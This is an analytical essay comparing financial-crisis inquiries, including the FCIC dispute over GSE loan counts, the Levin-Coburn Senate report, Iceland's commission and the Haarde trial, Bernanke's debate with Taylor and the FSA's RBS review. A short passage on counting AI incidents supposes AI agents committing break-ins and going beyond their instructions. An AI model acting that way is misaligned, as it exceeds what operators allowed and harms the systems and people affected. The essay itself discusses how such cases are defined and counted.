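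This is strong evidence against treating the two groups as one. A borrower with a score of 650 and a fixed-rate loan is much safer than one with the same score, no proof of income and a payment that is about to jump. Private lenders made many loans of the second kind. The staff's comparison can't separate the effect of a loan's terms from that of who financed it, but it shows that a low credit score alone does not make a loan as risky as the ones that led to the collapse of the private-label market.

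Min found the same pattern in the market as a whole. Government bodies, including the GSEs, owned or guaranteed 67 per cent of all mortgages but only 32 per cent of the seriously delinquent ones, so their loans were seriously delinquent at about half the average rate. Private-label securities held 13 per cent of mortgages but 42 per cent of the seriously delinquent ones, a rate more than three times the average.

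Other comparisons are less damaging to Pinto. Credit Union Times reported that only 1 per cent of all GSE loans were 90 days or more past due in 2008. That figure is from some months earlier and uses a slightly narrower measure, but the 6.2 per cent rate for the GSEs' low-score loans is still several times higher. It is also not far below the rate for Alt-A loans, which everyone counts as risky. *The Rise in Mortgage Defaults* (2008), a Federal Reserve paper, reports that a little over 9 per cent of Alt-A loans were seriously delinquent in July 2008, compared with over 21 per cent of subprime loans. The GSEs' low-score loans were much riskier than their other loans and much safer than subprime. Whether to call them "high risk" depends on which of those two facts seems more important.

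Min and his critics had this argument over a single chart. It gave a serious delinquency rate for each of four groups:

| Group of loans | Seriously delinquent |
|---|---|
| Subprime | 28.3% |
| Freddie Mac, credit scores of about 620 to 650 | 10.04% |
| Freddie Mac, down payment under 10 per cent | 8.45% |
| Conforming (loans that met the GSEs' standards) | 6.8% |

Min thought the two middle groups, which Pinto had classed as high risk, were close to the conforming loans. They are closer to these than to subprime, but low-score Freddie Mac loans still went bad about one and a half times as often as conforming loans. The economist Arnold Kling, writing for Econlib (2011), called the 6.8 per cent rate for conforming loans "horrible" and concluded that by this breakdown every category was high risk.

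Kling and Min disagreed about little once they separated how much risk the GSEs took from how their loans should be classified. Min commented that nobody who had studied the data would deny that the GSEs had taken on too much risk for companies with taxpayer backing. He said he objected only to equating their loans with private-label subprime. Kling replied in another Econlib post that he probably wouldn't use Pinto's definition either.

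### What Wallison and Pinto replied

Wallison's replies were less conciliatory. In a May 2011 article reposted by the blog Free Market Alternative (2011), he called Min's chart a mislabelled fake. In *The True Story of the Financial Crisis*, published in The American Spectator, he conceded that Min was virtually the only writer on the left who tried to use data, but dismissed his paper as a political screed.

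One of Wallison's better arguments was that the GSEs' loans had bankrupted them. In RealClearMarkets' *The Crisis Commission's Failure* (2011), he asked how the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission majority could call the GSEs' role "marginal" when the GSEs had made 12 million risky loans, enough to drive them into insolvency. The GSEs did become insolvent, but that is weak evidence about the quality of their loans. A company with almost no capital can fail even if its default rate is modest, and the majority called Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac the "kings of leverage" because they held so little capital against what they owned and guaranteed.

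His main answer was that government-backed lending had made the housing bubble bigger and longer, though he accepted that the market for private subprime bonds had been an important element in the crisis. He argued that rising prices hid the weakness of the private loans, since a borrower in trouble could sell or refinance, and that the low default rates drew investors into subprime bonds. On this argument, housing policy could still be the cause of the crisis even if private loans went bad four times as often as the GSEs' loans. The staff's comparison of delinquency rates doesn't address it, because those rates can't show what pushed up house prices.

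He added that investors had panicked because few of them knew how many risky loans the GSEs held. The commissioners argued about this in October 2010, according to meeting notes kept by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010). Wallison said that Fannie Mae's disclosure of its loans in bands of FICO scores did not really inform investors. The staff maintained that all the material was public. Investors could have added up the bands, but only those who already shared Pinto's view of what a score below 660 meant would have had a reason to.

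The SEC later took a position close to Wallison's. It sued former executives of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, alleging that they had misled investors by leaving "subprime-like" loans out of the subprime total. Wallison and Pinto cited the lawsuits as support. In a paper for the Center for American Progress, Min answered that the companies had used the industry's definition, so the case depended on what "subprime" meant. Even if proven, the allegation that executives should have disclosed more would not show that their loans caused the crisis.

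### Did the housing goals or the Community Reinvestment Act cause the lending?

Even if Pinto's 27 million were the right count, Wallison would still have to show that government policy produced the loans. His evidence for the policy's intent is good. The share of GSE purchases that had to be loans to lower-income borrowers began at 30 per cent, and HUD had raised it to 55 per cent by 2007. HUD also said openly that it wanted easier lending, writing in 2004 that "If the GSEs reach deeper into the subprime market, more borrowers will benefit". Meanwhile, the share of home purchase loans with a down payment below 3 per cent rose from 0.5 per cent in 1990 to almost 40 per cent by 2007.

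From this Wallison argued that there were too few creditworthy borrowers at those incomes to meet the goals, and that the GSEs, the FHA, the banks covered by the CRA and the lenders in HUD's programme had to lower their standards because they were all competing for the same borrowers. He called this the only plausible explanation, but there is another. Private lenders with no goals to meet made the worst loans, and they could have lowered their standards simply because investors would buy whatever they produced.

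By Min's estimate, Alt-A loans made up 65 per cent of the risky loans that Pinto attributed to the GSEs, and those loans would not have qualified for the housing goals. If he is right, the GSEs can't have bought about 8 million of their 12 million risky loans to meet the goals directly. They may have bought them for profit or to win back market share. In that case, the loans would be evidence that two government-backed companies were reckless, but much weaker evidence against the goals.

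The disagreement about the CRA also depended on which loans to count. Pinto attributed 2.24 million risky loans to the CRA, but he included loans that the law did not require. Min cited other researchers who found 378,000 CRA-eligible loans during the bubble. The Federal Reserve estimated that only about 6 per cent of high-cost loans, meaning loans with interest rates well above the market's, had any connection to the law. The commission's majority relied on this figure. It is good evidence that the CRA did not produce the expensive subprime loans. It is much weaker evidence about Pinto's categories, since a loan with a tiny down payment can carry an ordinary interest rate and so not count as high-cost.

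Economists later tested the CRA and the housing goals more directly. Both policies favour loans in neighbourhoods whose income falls below a fixed line. Lenders get credit for lending in neighbourhoods just below the line, but not in the nearly identical ones just above it. If the policies led to bad loans, defaults should jump at the line. The economists found no jump. They also found that areas served mostly by lenders covered by the CRA had lower delinquency.

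Sumit Agarwal and three co-authors found in 2012 that banks lent about 5 per cent more in the quarters around their CRA examinations, and that these loans defaulted about 15 per cent more often. This suggests the law did lead to some worse loans, but the effect is far too small to explain a national collapse, especially since few risky loans had any link to the law.

The neighbourhood test can detect harm only if the harm is greater on one side of the line. If Fannie Mae had relaxed its down-payment rules for everyone to meet its goals, standards would have fallen equally on both sides, and the economists would have found nothing. Wallison claimed a decline across the whole market, so the test does not rule out his theory. But he is left without direct evidence for it, and the much worse record of private-label loans is hard to reconcile with a theory that government policy was the main cause.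 The majority's view that the goals contributed only marginally to the GSEs' risky lending is better supported, though less certain than the majority made it sound.

### Counting AI failures

Counts of AI failures also depend on definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, includes events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 used it to report 233 incidents in 2024, 56 per cent more than the year before. Leaving out the near misses would lower the count and might change the trend. The total also depends on which events journalists notice and what the editors treat as one event. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 could be counted as one incident or as one for each agent that took part.

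The choice of definition matters more when the category includes a cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents committed 100 break-ins. In 50 of them, an employee had left a password exposed and the agent had also gone beyond its instructions. In 30, only the employee had made a mistake, and in 20, only the agent had exceeded its instructions. A developer who counts every case with a human mistake can say that humans caused 80 per cent of the break-ins. A campaigner who counts every case in which the agent exceeded its instructions can say that 70 per cent were misaligned, meaning that the AI pursued something its operators did not want. If the developer insists that a case is misaligned only when no human made a mistake, the misaligned share falls to 20 per cent.

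The AI case is probably harder than the mortgage one. The commission's staff could check Pinto's category against whether borrowers paid, which did not depend on his definition. There is no equivalent check for "misaligned". The closest is to run the model again in the same conditions and see whether it does the same thing, which requires the model, the instructions and the transcripts (the stored records of what the agents did). An investigator who publishes those records case by case, listing the human mistakes separately from the agent's conduct, at least lets critics recount with their own definition.

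## Two inquiries that each produced a single account: a US Senate subcommittee and Iceland's commission

While the FCIC was splitting along party lines, a Democrat and a Republican in the US Senate were working on a joint report on the crisis, which they published in April 2011, three months after the FCIC's. By then Iceland, whose three largest banks had all collapsed in one week of October 2008, already had a single official account from a three-person commission. But when Iceland's parliament used that account to decide whom to prosecute, it split 33 to 30.

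### The Senate subcommittee's four case studies

The Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations is a Senate panel that can compel people to testify and hand over documents. Carl Levin, a Democrat, chaired it, and Tom Coburn was its senior Republican. Its staff started investigating the crisis in November 2008, six months before Congress created the FCIC. According to the subcommittee's 635-page report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, they conducted over 150 interviews and depositions and reviewed tens of millions of pages, including board minutes and mortgage analyses. The senators also published more than 700 new documents, according to a press release reposted by the blog beSpacific (2011).

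The Senate subcommittee's staff investigated four areas in depth rather than trying to explain the whole crisis. Together, the four areas follow a bad mortgage from the lender to the investor. DataHub's summary of the report, *Senate (HSGAC) Report on Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, contrasts this approach with the FCIC's overview.

The lender was Washington Mutual (WaMu), the largest American bank ever to fail. It sold high-risk mortgages to Wall Street, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac while its executives were predicting that the housing bubble would burst. According to Levin's archived Senate page, also called *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, the bank paid loan officers more for making large volumes of risky loans, and more still if they overcharged the borrower or added a stiff penalty for early repayment.

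The second study covered the Office of Thrift Supervision, the federal agency that supervised WaMu. Its examiners recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank between 2004 and 2008, but the agency took no public enforcement action over the bank's lending. The agency was funded by fees from the banks it supervised, and WaMu paid the most. By the time the report came out, Congress had abolished the agency in the Dodd-Frank Act.

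For the third study, the staff used internal emails from Moody's and Standard & Poor's to show that analysts had worried about outdated models and about losing business to the other agency. The agencies later cut to junk more than 90 per cent of the top ratings they had given to subprime mortgage bonds from 2006 and 2007. The staff considered the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 to be the most immediate trigger of the crisis.

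The last study covered two banks that packaged mortgage bonds into CDOs and sold them. Deutsche Bank's top CDO trader privately called mortgage securities "crap" while the bank sold them to clients. Goldman Sachs bet heavily in 2007 that such securities would fall in value, and the staff concluded that the bank had sold CDOs without telling buyers how much it would gain if the CDOs failed. Goldman denied misleading anyone.

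### Why Levin and Coburn could agree

The majority and minority staffs worked on the inquiry together. On the day of their first hearing, in April 2010, Levin and Coburn published a joint memo on WaMu's lending, with the supporting documents as exhibits. By the time they had to approve a final report, both offices had been reading the same emails for two years.

Levin voted for Dodd-Frank and Coburn voted against it, but they could sign the same report because their staff had asked questions that could be answered from company records. Senators of either party could see from a pay plan whether WaMu rewarded loan officers for overcharging borrowers. No document shows whether such pay plans did more damage than housing policy or low interest rates, but the senators did not have to decide that. Their stated goal, as quoted in a notice about the report in Trexler Library's *Wall Street and the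 Financial Crisis*, was to identify "some of the root causes".

This wording left room for disagreement about WaMu's sales to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A reader who shares Wallison's view can take the sales as evidence that the GSEs created the demand for bad loans, while one who agrees with the FCIC's majority can take them as evidence of a reckless private lender. Both can accept the finding because it covers only WaMu's making of the loans and who bought them.

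The narrow questions probably explain only part of the agreement. Levin and Coburn chose to work together, whereas rival party leaders had picked the ten FCIC commissioners. Either senator could have refused to sign, so each had a reason to compromise. Even the FCIC's members agreed on most of the facts. They split over which facts mattered most, a question the Senate staff mostly avoided.

The four case studies left large gaps. The staff picked WaMu because its failure was so spectacular, so the case cannot show how many other lenders behaved similarly or how much of the total loss came from them. None of the studies was about the housing goals, foreign capital, AIG or the run on short-term funding that turned losses into a panic. The Washington Times (2011) still began its report by claiming that the crisis might have been avoided if not for corruption in business and regulation. In the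 same article, Levin claimed only that its absence would have "helped avoid" the collapse, which the case studies support much better.

Agreement on the facts about Goldman also did not settle whether anyone had committed a crime. Levin wanted prosecutors to examine the bank's conduct. In August 2012 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute Goldman or its employees over the matters in the report.

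### Iceland's commission and its powers

Iceland's commission had a much broader task. In December 2008 the parliament, the Althingi, asked it to find out why the banks had failed and to judge whether anyone had made mistakes or been negligent in regulating them.

Parliament chose the members mostly by office. Althingi's *Frumvarp til laga um rannsókn á aðdraganda og orsökum falls íslensku bankanna* (2008), the bill as it stood after its second reading, reserved the chair for a Supreme Court judge, the second seat for the parliamentary ombudsman, who handles complaints against the government, and the third for an expert in economics or finance. Parliament's presidium, the politicians who serve as Speaker and deputy speakers, picked the judge and the expert, but no party had seats of its own to fill. The official page of the Special Investigation Commission (2010) lists the members as the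 judge Páll Hreinsson, the ombudsman Tryggvi Gunnarsson and Sigríður Benediktsdóttir, an economist who taught at Yale.

Parliament also gave the commission far more access than the FCIC had. Everyone had to hand over what it asked for, even material normally protected by bank secrecy, state security or the confidentiality of cabinet minutes. If someone refused, a district court could order them to comply and the police would enforce the order. The commission could search offices and seize documents. Anyone who lied to it, or hid or destroyed evidence, faced up to two years in prison. In exchange, prosecutors could not use what people told the commission as evidence against them in a criminal case.

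Iceland's commission could publish secret information when it needed to justify its conclusions. It could disclose a person's private finances only if the public interest clearly outweighed the person's own. The FCIC, by contrast, had to negotiate dozens of confidentiality agreements before it saw many of its documents.

The commission met in private. It held formal hearings with 147 people and meetings with another 183, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Haarde v. Iceland* (2017). Before it accused officials of negligence, it had to write to them and give them time to reply. It published these letters. For example, *Viðauki 11* (2010), an annex published under the commission's Icelandic name, Rannsóknarnefnd Alþingis, contains its correspondence with Jónas Fr. Jónsson, who had run the financial regulator.

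Members who disagreed with a conclusion could record a separate opinion, so the rules did not force them to produce a single account. The commission reported on 12 April 2010, more than five months after parliament's original target.

### What the commission found in the loan books

The Special Investigation Commission's *Causes of the Collapse of the Icelandic Banks* (2010) mainly attributes the collapse to the banks growing too fast and becoming too big. Their assets rose from just over Iceland's annual output at the turn of the century to nine times annual output at the end of 2007. By then the country's short-term debts, most of them incurred to finance the banks, were fifteen times the central bank's foreign currency reserves. If foreign lenders stopped renewing their loans, nobody in Iceland could replace the money.

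In the second half of 2007, even as credit was drying up internationally, the Icelandic parent banks more than doubled their loans to foreign borrowers. The commission inferred that many of these borrowers had come to Iceland because other banks had turned them away.

The commission's most striking findings were about the banks' own shareholders. Because it could see individual loans, it could add up what each bank had lent to its main owners and their connected companies. At Glitnir, a new board took over in spring 2007 after the investment company Baugur and its associates increased their stake. Within a year the bank's loans to that group rose from about €900 million to nearly €2 billion. From the start of 2007, Kaupthing made more than half of its loans to Exista, its largest shareholder, without specific collateral. Landsbanki lent €153 million to a holding company of Björgólfur Thor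 Björgólfsson, one of its principal owners, on 30 September 2008, a week before the state seized the bank. The commission concluded that the owners of all the big banks had "abnormally easy access to loans", apparently because they were owners.

Part of this finding depended on which customers counted as connected, because a bank could not lend more than 25 per cent of its capital to one customer or a group of connected customers. In March 2007 the regulator calculated that Landsbanki's exposure to Björgólfsson and his companies was 49.7 per cent of its capital. Landsbanki disagreed because it treated Actavis, a drug company in which he held 39 per cent, as a separate customer. The regulator let the bank report the loans separately one more time, the bank did so again the following quarter, and in September the regulator dropped the case.

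As with subprime loans in the United States, the result depended on the definition, but Iceland's commission had data on the underlying loans and could apply one method to every bank. In the full report, Rannsóknarnefnd Alþingis applies this method to thirty named groups of borrowers, and separately lists loans to members of parliament and journalists. Critics of the method therefore had something specific to dispute.

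Björgólfsson did dispute it in *Conspectus on the SIC report*, published on his site btb.is, complaining that the commission had misinterpreted events and had never asked him for an explanation. This was a weakness in the procedure, because the commission had to offer a hearing to officials it might accuse of negligence but not to owners who came out badly in the report. His complaint casts less doubt on the figures, because the commission took them from the banks' and the regulator's files.

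### The challenge to one member's impartiality

In March 2009, early in the inquiry, Benediktsdóttir told a Yale student magazine that she felt the collapse resulted from "extreme greed on the part of many and reckless complacency by the institutions" in charge of regulation and financial stability. *The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* (2023) gives the fullest account of what followed, but the book defends the former prime minister and is hostile to the commission.

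By that account, Hreinsson and Gunnarsson asked her to withdraw and she refused. They took the problem to the Speaker, who told them to rule on it themselves. After a media campaign in her support, they decided that she could stay because her remarks were general and named no institution. The book attributes the decision to political pressure, which is possible, but its author had a clear motive for thinking so.

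Even if nobody pressured the two members, their ruling was weak. Iceland had one financial regulator and one central bank, so everyone knew which institutions their colleague meant, and the commission later found the heads of both negligent. The two members also should not have judged her, because they had already asked her to leave. An outside judge could have ruled with more authority, perhaps with the same result.

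Her remark weakens the commission's verdict on officials more than its account of the loans, which other people could check. Her colleagues had ties of their own. Gunnarsson's son, for example, had lost his job at Landsbanki in the collapse, and his daughter-in-law had worked for the regulator. Parliament had foreseen such ties and required members to publish their families' professional links to the banks and authorities, along with their own shareholdings and debts. An inquiry into an AI failure would face a similar problem, because many of the people who understand the leading developers have worked for them or criticised them in public.

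### Seven officials accused of negligence

In February 2010 the commission notified twelve people that it might accuse them of negligence. After reading their replies, it named seven in the final report: Haarde, his finance minister Árni Mathiesen, his business minister Björgvin Sigurðsson, the three governors of the central bank, and Jónsson. One of the governors, David Oddsson, was a former prime minister. The Independent reported that Hreinsson also said Oddsson and Haarde had withheld information from the relevant ministers in spring 2008.

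*The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* complains that the accused had only 10 or 11 days to answer a thirteen-month investigation. That may have been the first deadline, but the commission wrote to Haarde on 8 February and he replied on 24 February. Jónsson also took 16 days, after the commission wrote to him twice about extending his deadline. Sixteen days is still short, but the commission dropped five names, which suggests it took the replies seriously.

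The book has a better argument about the word "negligence". Parliament passed the commission's law after the banks had failed, and the commission used the word broadly, to include misjudging information or not asking for more. It accused Haarde, for instance, of failing to commission an analysis of what a banking collapse would cost the state, and the governors of refusing emergency loans to Landsbanki and Glitnir without first gathering enough information. Officials could hardly have known in 2008 that anyone would judge them by this standard. But the commission was not a criminal court, and an inquiry can reasonably criticise conduct that was legal at the time.

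Iceland's commission, Rannsóknarnefnd Alþingis, told one of the governors in a letter that it had concentrated on the conduct that mattered most to the causes of the collapse. It was therefore claiming both that officials had performed badly and that their poor performance had contributed to the collapse. The second claim is much harder to prove, and it caused trouble when the case reached court.

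### Parliament votes on whom to prosecute

Haarde resigned in January 2009, while the commission was working, and his coalition partner, the Social Democratic Alliance, formed a government with the Left-Green Movement. Under the original bill, the Speaker and the party leaders were to propose how parliament should respond to the report. In December 2009 the new majority gave that task to a committee of nine members of parliament, through Althingi's *Frumvarp til laga um breytingu á lögum nr. 142/2008* (2009).

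The committee also had to consider whether to prosecute former ministers. Five of its members wanted to prosecute four ministers, two wanted to prosecute three, and the two from Haarde's Independence Party wanted to prosecute nobody. The proposal for four included Ingibjörg Gísladóttir, the former foreign minister and leader of the Social Democrats, whom the commission had not found negligent. On 28 September 2010 parliament voted on each minister separately. The totals below add up the votes by party given in the European Court of Human Rights judgment.

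| Former minister | Party | Commission found negligence | Votes to prosecute | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geir Haarde | Independence Party | Yes | 33 | 30 |
| Árni Mathiesen | Independence Party | Yes | 31 | 32 |
| Ingibjörg Gísladóttir | Social Democrats | No | 29 | 34 |
| Björgvin Sigurðsson | Social Democrats | Yes | 27 | 35 |

Every Independence Party member voted against all four prosecutions, and every Left-Green member voted for all four. Eight Social Democrats decided the result. All eight voted to prosecute Haarde and six to prosecute Mathiesen, but only four voted to prosecute their own former leader and two to prosecute Sigurðsson. As a result, the former leader, whom the commission had not accused, received more votes for prosecution than Sigurðsson, whom it had.

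The eight had at least one reason unrelated to party. Two Social Democrats on the committee argued that others had kept Sigurðsson uninformed, which fits Hreinsson's remarks about hidden information. But this reason does not explain why Gísladóttir, who took part in the main decisions with Haarde, fared better than Mathiesen. The simplest explanation is that the members found it easier to prosecute the other party's ministers.

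### The trial of Geir Haarde

A special Court of Impeachment tried Haarde in March 2012. Seven of its fifteen judges were legal professionals, and parliament had appointed the other eight. The court had already dismissed two of the six charges as too vague.

The court unanimously acquitted him on three other charges: failing to make a working group on financial stability effective, failing to shrink the banks, and failing to get Landsbanki's Icesave accounts, which held British savers' deposits, moved into a British subsidiary. The judges held that the prosecution had not shown that these steps could or would have averted the danger or reduced it considerably.

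They convicted him by nine votes to six on the last charge, failing to hold cabinet meetings on important government matters as the constitution required. The majority relied on the minutes of 52 meetings between February and October 2008, which showed that the cabinet had not discussed the danger to the banks until the last four. The court imposed no punishment and ordered the state to pay the legal costs.

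The court convicted Haarde on the one charge that did not require the prosecution to prove an effect on the crisis, since failing to hold the meetings was an offence whatever its consequences. The majority suggested that a proper cabinet policy might have lessened the damage, but the conviction didn't depend on it. On the charges where the prosecution had to show that another decision would have made a difference, all fifteen judges found the evidence insufficient, although they had the commission's database, Haarde's emails and 40 witnesses.

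Haarde took his case to the European Court of Human Rights and lost. The court's *Trial of former Icelandic Prime Minister for negligence in 2008 bank crisis* (2017) reports that the judges unanimously found no violation of his right to a fair trial and rejected, by six votes to one, his complaint that the offence was not clear in law. But Ögmundur Jónasson, one of the members of parliament who had voted to prosecute, later said that the process had been political and that he had been wrong. The courts also dealt with bankers' trials for years. In January 2025 the European Court ruled on complaints from bank staff in *Case of Jóhannes Baldursson and Birkir Kristinsson v. Iceland* (2025), including one about whether the tribunal had been impartial.

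### Agreeing on facts and agreeing on blame

Opposing sides can agree about what happened, such as the size of Glitnir's loans to Baugur, and still disagree about who should answer for it. To agree on blame, they must also accept a standard of conduct, a view of what would have happened if someone had met it, and usually a decision about which of several responsible people to hold to account. In Iceland, people came to agree on much of what happened but on very little of the blame.

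Agreement on the facts extended even to the commission's harshest critic. *The Impeachment Case Against Geir H. Haarde* calls the commission biased and its verdicts unfair, but accepts that it "convincingly demonstrated" the banks' recklessness. The book disputes the commission's explanation that the banks had become too big, which it compares with saying that glass breaks because it is breakable. Switzerland and Scotland had relatively bigger banking sectors that did not collapse, and large Danish banks survived, the book argues, because the Federal Reserve lent dollars to Denmark's central bank. The Federal Reserve refused the same help to Iceland. Britain then closed Kaupthing's British subsidiary, which brought down the parent.

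These are serious points, but the comparison with glass is unfair. The commission argued that the banks had outgrown any authority able to rescue them, not simply that they were large, which explains why a Scottish bank backed by the British government could survive. It also recorded that Iceland had sought foreign loans in 2008 and obtained almost none. Both sides therefore accept that the banks were too large for Iceland and that foreign governments did not rescue them. Either could be a but-for cause. The commission emphasised the banks' size, which Icelanders could have controlled, just as the FCIC's majority had emphasised what Americans could have controlled. Haarde's defenders emphasise the lack of foreign help, which he could not control.

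### Did Iceland have an easier question?

One possible objection is that Iceland is too small to be a useful comparison for the United States. It had three big banks, one regulator and one central bank, and all three banks failed within days of each other. The FCIC had to explain 22 topics, a mortgage market with thousands of lenders, and every major financial failure over 20 months.

The size of the banks does not explain the difference well. In mid-2008 the three Icelandic banks had assets of about 14,400 billion krónur, roughly $180 billion at the exchange rates of the time. WaMu alone had more than $300 billion, and the Senate staff produced an agreed account of it. The commission's mandate was not especially narrow either. It covered the banks, the law, the regulators and the government, and a separate group of three scholars examined whether ethics had played a part.

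The objection is stronger when it concerns events outside Iceland. Iceland's commission could take the international credit squeeze as given and ask why the country's banks were so exposed to it. The FCIC had to explain the squeeze, and much of the American dispute was about its causes, including why so many bad mortgages existed and why losses on them frightened lenders everywhere. A commission that doesn't have to explain the first failure has fewer causes to weigh against each other.

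Iceland's small size also made the inquiry harder in some ways. Investigators without ties to the banks were difficult to find, and the people under investigation included the prime minister who had proposed the inquiry and a central bank governor who had previously been prime minister. Having fewer suspects also did not help parliament agree on blame. The commission had access to individual loans and no seats allotted to political parties, which probably helped at least as much as the country's size, and a larger country could copy both.

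## Regulators reporting on their own failures: the Federal Reserve and Britain's Financial Services Authority

Regulators already held many of the files on the crisis, so they could investigate it without special powers, but they also had reputations to protect. The Federal Reserve and the Financial Services Authority (FSA), which supervised British banks until 2013, both explained events for which others blamed them, and outsiders made both disclose more than they had planned.

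### Ben Bernanke and John Taylor on low interest rates

In *Monetary Policy and the Housing Bubble*, a speech to the American Economic Association on 3 January 2010, Bernanke (2010) argued that weak regulation had fed the housing boom and that low interest rates had mattered little. He was answering John Taylor of Stanford, who thought the Federal Reserve had cut its main rate too far from 6.5 per cent, its level in late 2000, and then kept it low for too long.

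Taylor's evidence was a formula, the Taylor rule, for the rate a central bank should set:

rate = 2 + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

The output gap is the percentage by which the economy's output is above or below its normal level. From 2002 to 2006 the actual rate averaged about 2 percentage points below the one the formula prescribed.

Bernanke kept the formula but replaced current inflation with forecasts made at the time, because interest rates affect the economy with a delay. The change has a large effect, since each point of inflation moves the prescribed rate by 1.5 points. Suppose inflation is 3 per cent, the central bank expects 2 per cent, and output is 1 per cent below normal. Taylor's version prescribes a rate of 5 per cent and Bernanke's prescribes 3.5. Using forecasts, Bernanke found that the Federal Reserve had set rates close to those the formula prescribed.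 He added that Taylor's version would have prescribed rates of 7 to 8 per cent in the first nine months of 2008, just before the panic.

Low interest rates could have inflated house prices even if they were a reasonable decision, so Bernanke also estimated their effect. Prices were already rising by 7 to 8 per cent a year in 1998 and 1999, before rates fell, although they rose fastest in 2004 and 2005. His staff simulated policy under the original Taylor rule and found that a buyer with a variable-rate loan on a typical house would have paid only about $75 more a month at first. Interest-only loans and other exotic mortgages lowered initial payments by much more. Across 20 industrial countries, differences in monetary policy explained about 5 per cent of the variation in house-price growth, while differences in foreign capital inflows explained about 31 per cent. Bernanke concluded that stricter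 supervision of lending would have worked better than higher rates, and he admitted that regulators' efforts had come too late or been insufficient.

Taylor (2010) replied a week later in the Wall Street Journal with *The Fed and the Crisis*. He objected that the Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts had been too low, and said that average private forecasts, put into the same formula, still showed that interest rates had been too low. He took this result from Athanasios Orphanides and Volker Wieland, whose method Bernanke had used to construct some of his own forecasts. Bernanke had also cited Marek Jarociński and Frank Smets for the view that monetary policy explained little of the rise in house prices, but Taylor quoted them as writing that easy policy had "contributed to the boom" of 2004 and 2005.

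Bernanke had been a governor of the Federal Reserve for much of the low-rate period, and the Senate was about to vote on his second term as chairman. Much of his evidence came from his own staff. In *Ben Bernanke's AEA Speech* (2010), on his blog Economics One, Taylor pointed out that seven of them had released a working paper just before the speech. But the Federal Reserve also regulated mortgage lending, so Bernanke was moving the blame from one of its jobs to another. Blaming regulation still suited him in one way, because the remedy was stronger regulators, and Congress was writing the Dodd-Frank Act at the time. The remedy for bad interest rate policy might have been a rule that limited his freedom to set rates. Taylor had devised such a rule, so he had a stake too.

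The forecasts are the weakest part of Bernanke's case. A central bank that underestimates inflation will always find its low rates appropriate when it judges them by its own forecasts. That is a fair defence of the officials' good faith, but it is little evidence of what the low rates did to house prices. The $75 estimate is better evidence, although it assumes that rates would have been only 0.7 points higher on average, because in the simulation tighter policy slows the economy and so lowers the rate the formula prescribes. The comparison between countries is less useful than it looks, because nearly all 20 had rates below those the formula prescribed, and a cause they share cannot explain the differences between them.

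In Econbrowser's *Bernanke grades the Fed* (2010), an outside economist agrees with Bernanke's conclusions "only up to a point" and lists Arnold Kling and Paul Krugman, who disagree on most political questions, among the others who did. This partial agreement seems right, because low rates probably added something to a boom that had started without them, and bad lending mattered more. Bernanke had allowed for "some contribution" from monetary policy, so Taylor was a little unfair to suggest that the Federal Reserve would not admit the possibility. Taylor could test much of the argument because most of the data were public. One exception was the staff's inflation forecasts from 2005 onwards, which Bernanke had replaced with figures built from published projections.

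### The fight over the Federal Reserve's records

Taylor ended his article by asking the Federal Reserve to evaluate all its crisis actions openly, including the rescue of AIG. The Federal Reserve was fighting in court to keep part of the evidence secret. Bloomberg News had sued under the Freedom of Information Act in November 2008 to find out which banks had borrowed from the Federal Reserve and what they had pledged as security, and Fox News Network sued over similar records. The Federal Reserve answered that if it named the borrowers, their customers might flee, and banks in the next panic would wait too long to ask for help.

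In 2009 one judge ruled for Bloomberg and another ruled against Fox. In March 2010 an appeals court ruled for both news organisations. An association of large banks then appealed, and in March 2011 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

On 1 December 2010, in a separate release that Congress had required in the Dodd-Frank Act, the Federal Reserve published details of more than 21,000 transactions from its emergency programmes. People already knew that it had lent enormous sums, but they could now see who had received the money. The recipients included foreign banks and industrial companies such as General Electric and Harley-Davidson, as well as Wall Street firms, which made it hard to describe the rescue as help for a few American banks.

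The December release left out loans from the discount window, through which the Federal Reserve ordinarily lends to banks that need cash, so the lawsuits still mattered. When the Federal Reserve released those records at the end of March 2011, they showed that foreign banks, including Dexia of Belgium, had been among the heaviest borrowers at the height of the panic. The FCIC had published its report and shut down before the records came out.

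The harm the Federal Reserve predicted did not occur, but the loans were more than two years old, so this is weak evidence about what would happen if it named borrowers during a panic. As a compromise, Congress required the Federal Reserve in Dodd-Frank to name discount-window borrowers after about two years.

The Federal Reserve released the transcripts of its 2008 policy meetings in February 2014, after the usual delay of about five years and a few weeks after Bernanke had left office. The public had known since 2008 that officials left interest rates unchanged on 16 September, the day after Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. The transcripts showed that they did so because several officials were still worried about inflation and did not yet see how much damage the panic would do. This made it harder to believe that the Federal Reserve had understood the crisis throughout. However, none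 of the three releases did much to settle the argument with Taylor about decisions made years earlier.

### Royal Bank of Scotland

Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) failed in October 2008, and the British government put £45.5 billion into it. In December 2010 the FSA closed its investigation with a brief statement. UK Parliament's *Terms of reference for review of FSA's report into failure of RBS* (2011) records that the FSA said it could not publish its detailed findings for legal reasons. It had based them on three reports by the accountants PricewaterhouseCoopers.

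The House of Commons Treasury Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, protested that the public still had no adequate explanation. On 13 December it asked the FSA to reconsider. Two days later the FSA agreed to write a report for publication and offered to include its own supervision of RBS. In March 2011 the committee asked for an independent review of the report, and the FSA accepted.

The committee appointed Sir David Walker, a former banker, and Bill Knight, a lawyer. It asked them whether the FSA had fairly summarised the evidence that it and the accountants had gathered, and its analysis of its own supervision. It did not ask them to decide for themselves why RBS failed. The Independent's *Walker and Knight asked to review FSA report on RBS* reports that they were paid, had a small support staff and would go through thousands of pages of evidence. They could also hear from people the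 FSA had not consulted, according to Business Recorder's *Independent experts take control of RBS* (2011). This mattered because the accountants had been working on enforcement, and an investigator looking for rule-breaking by bankers has little reason to ask what their supervisors were doing.

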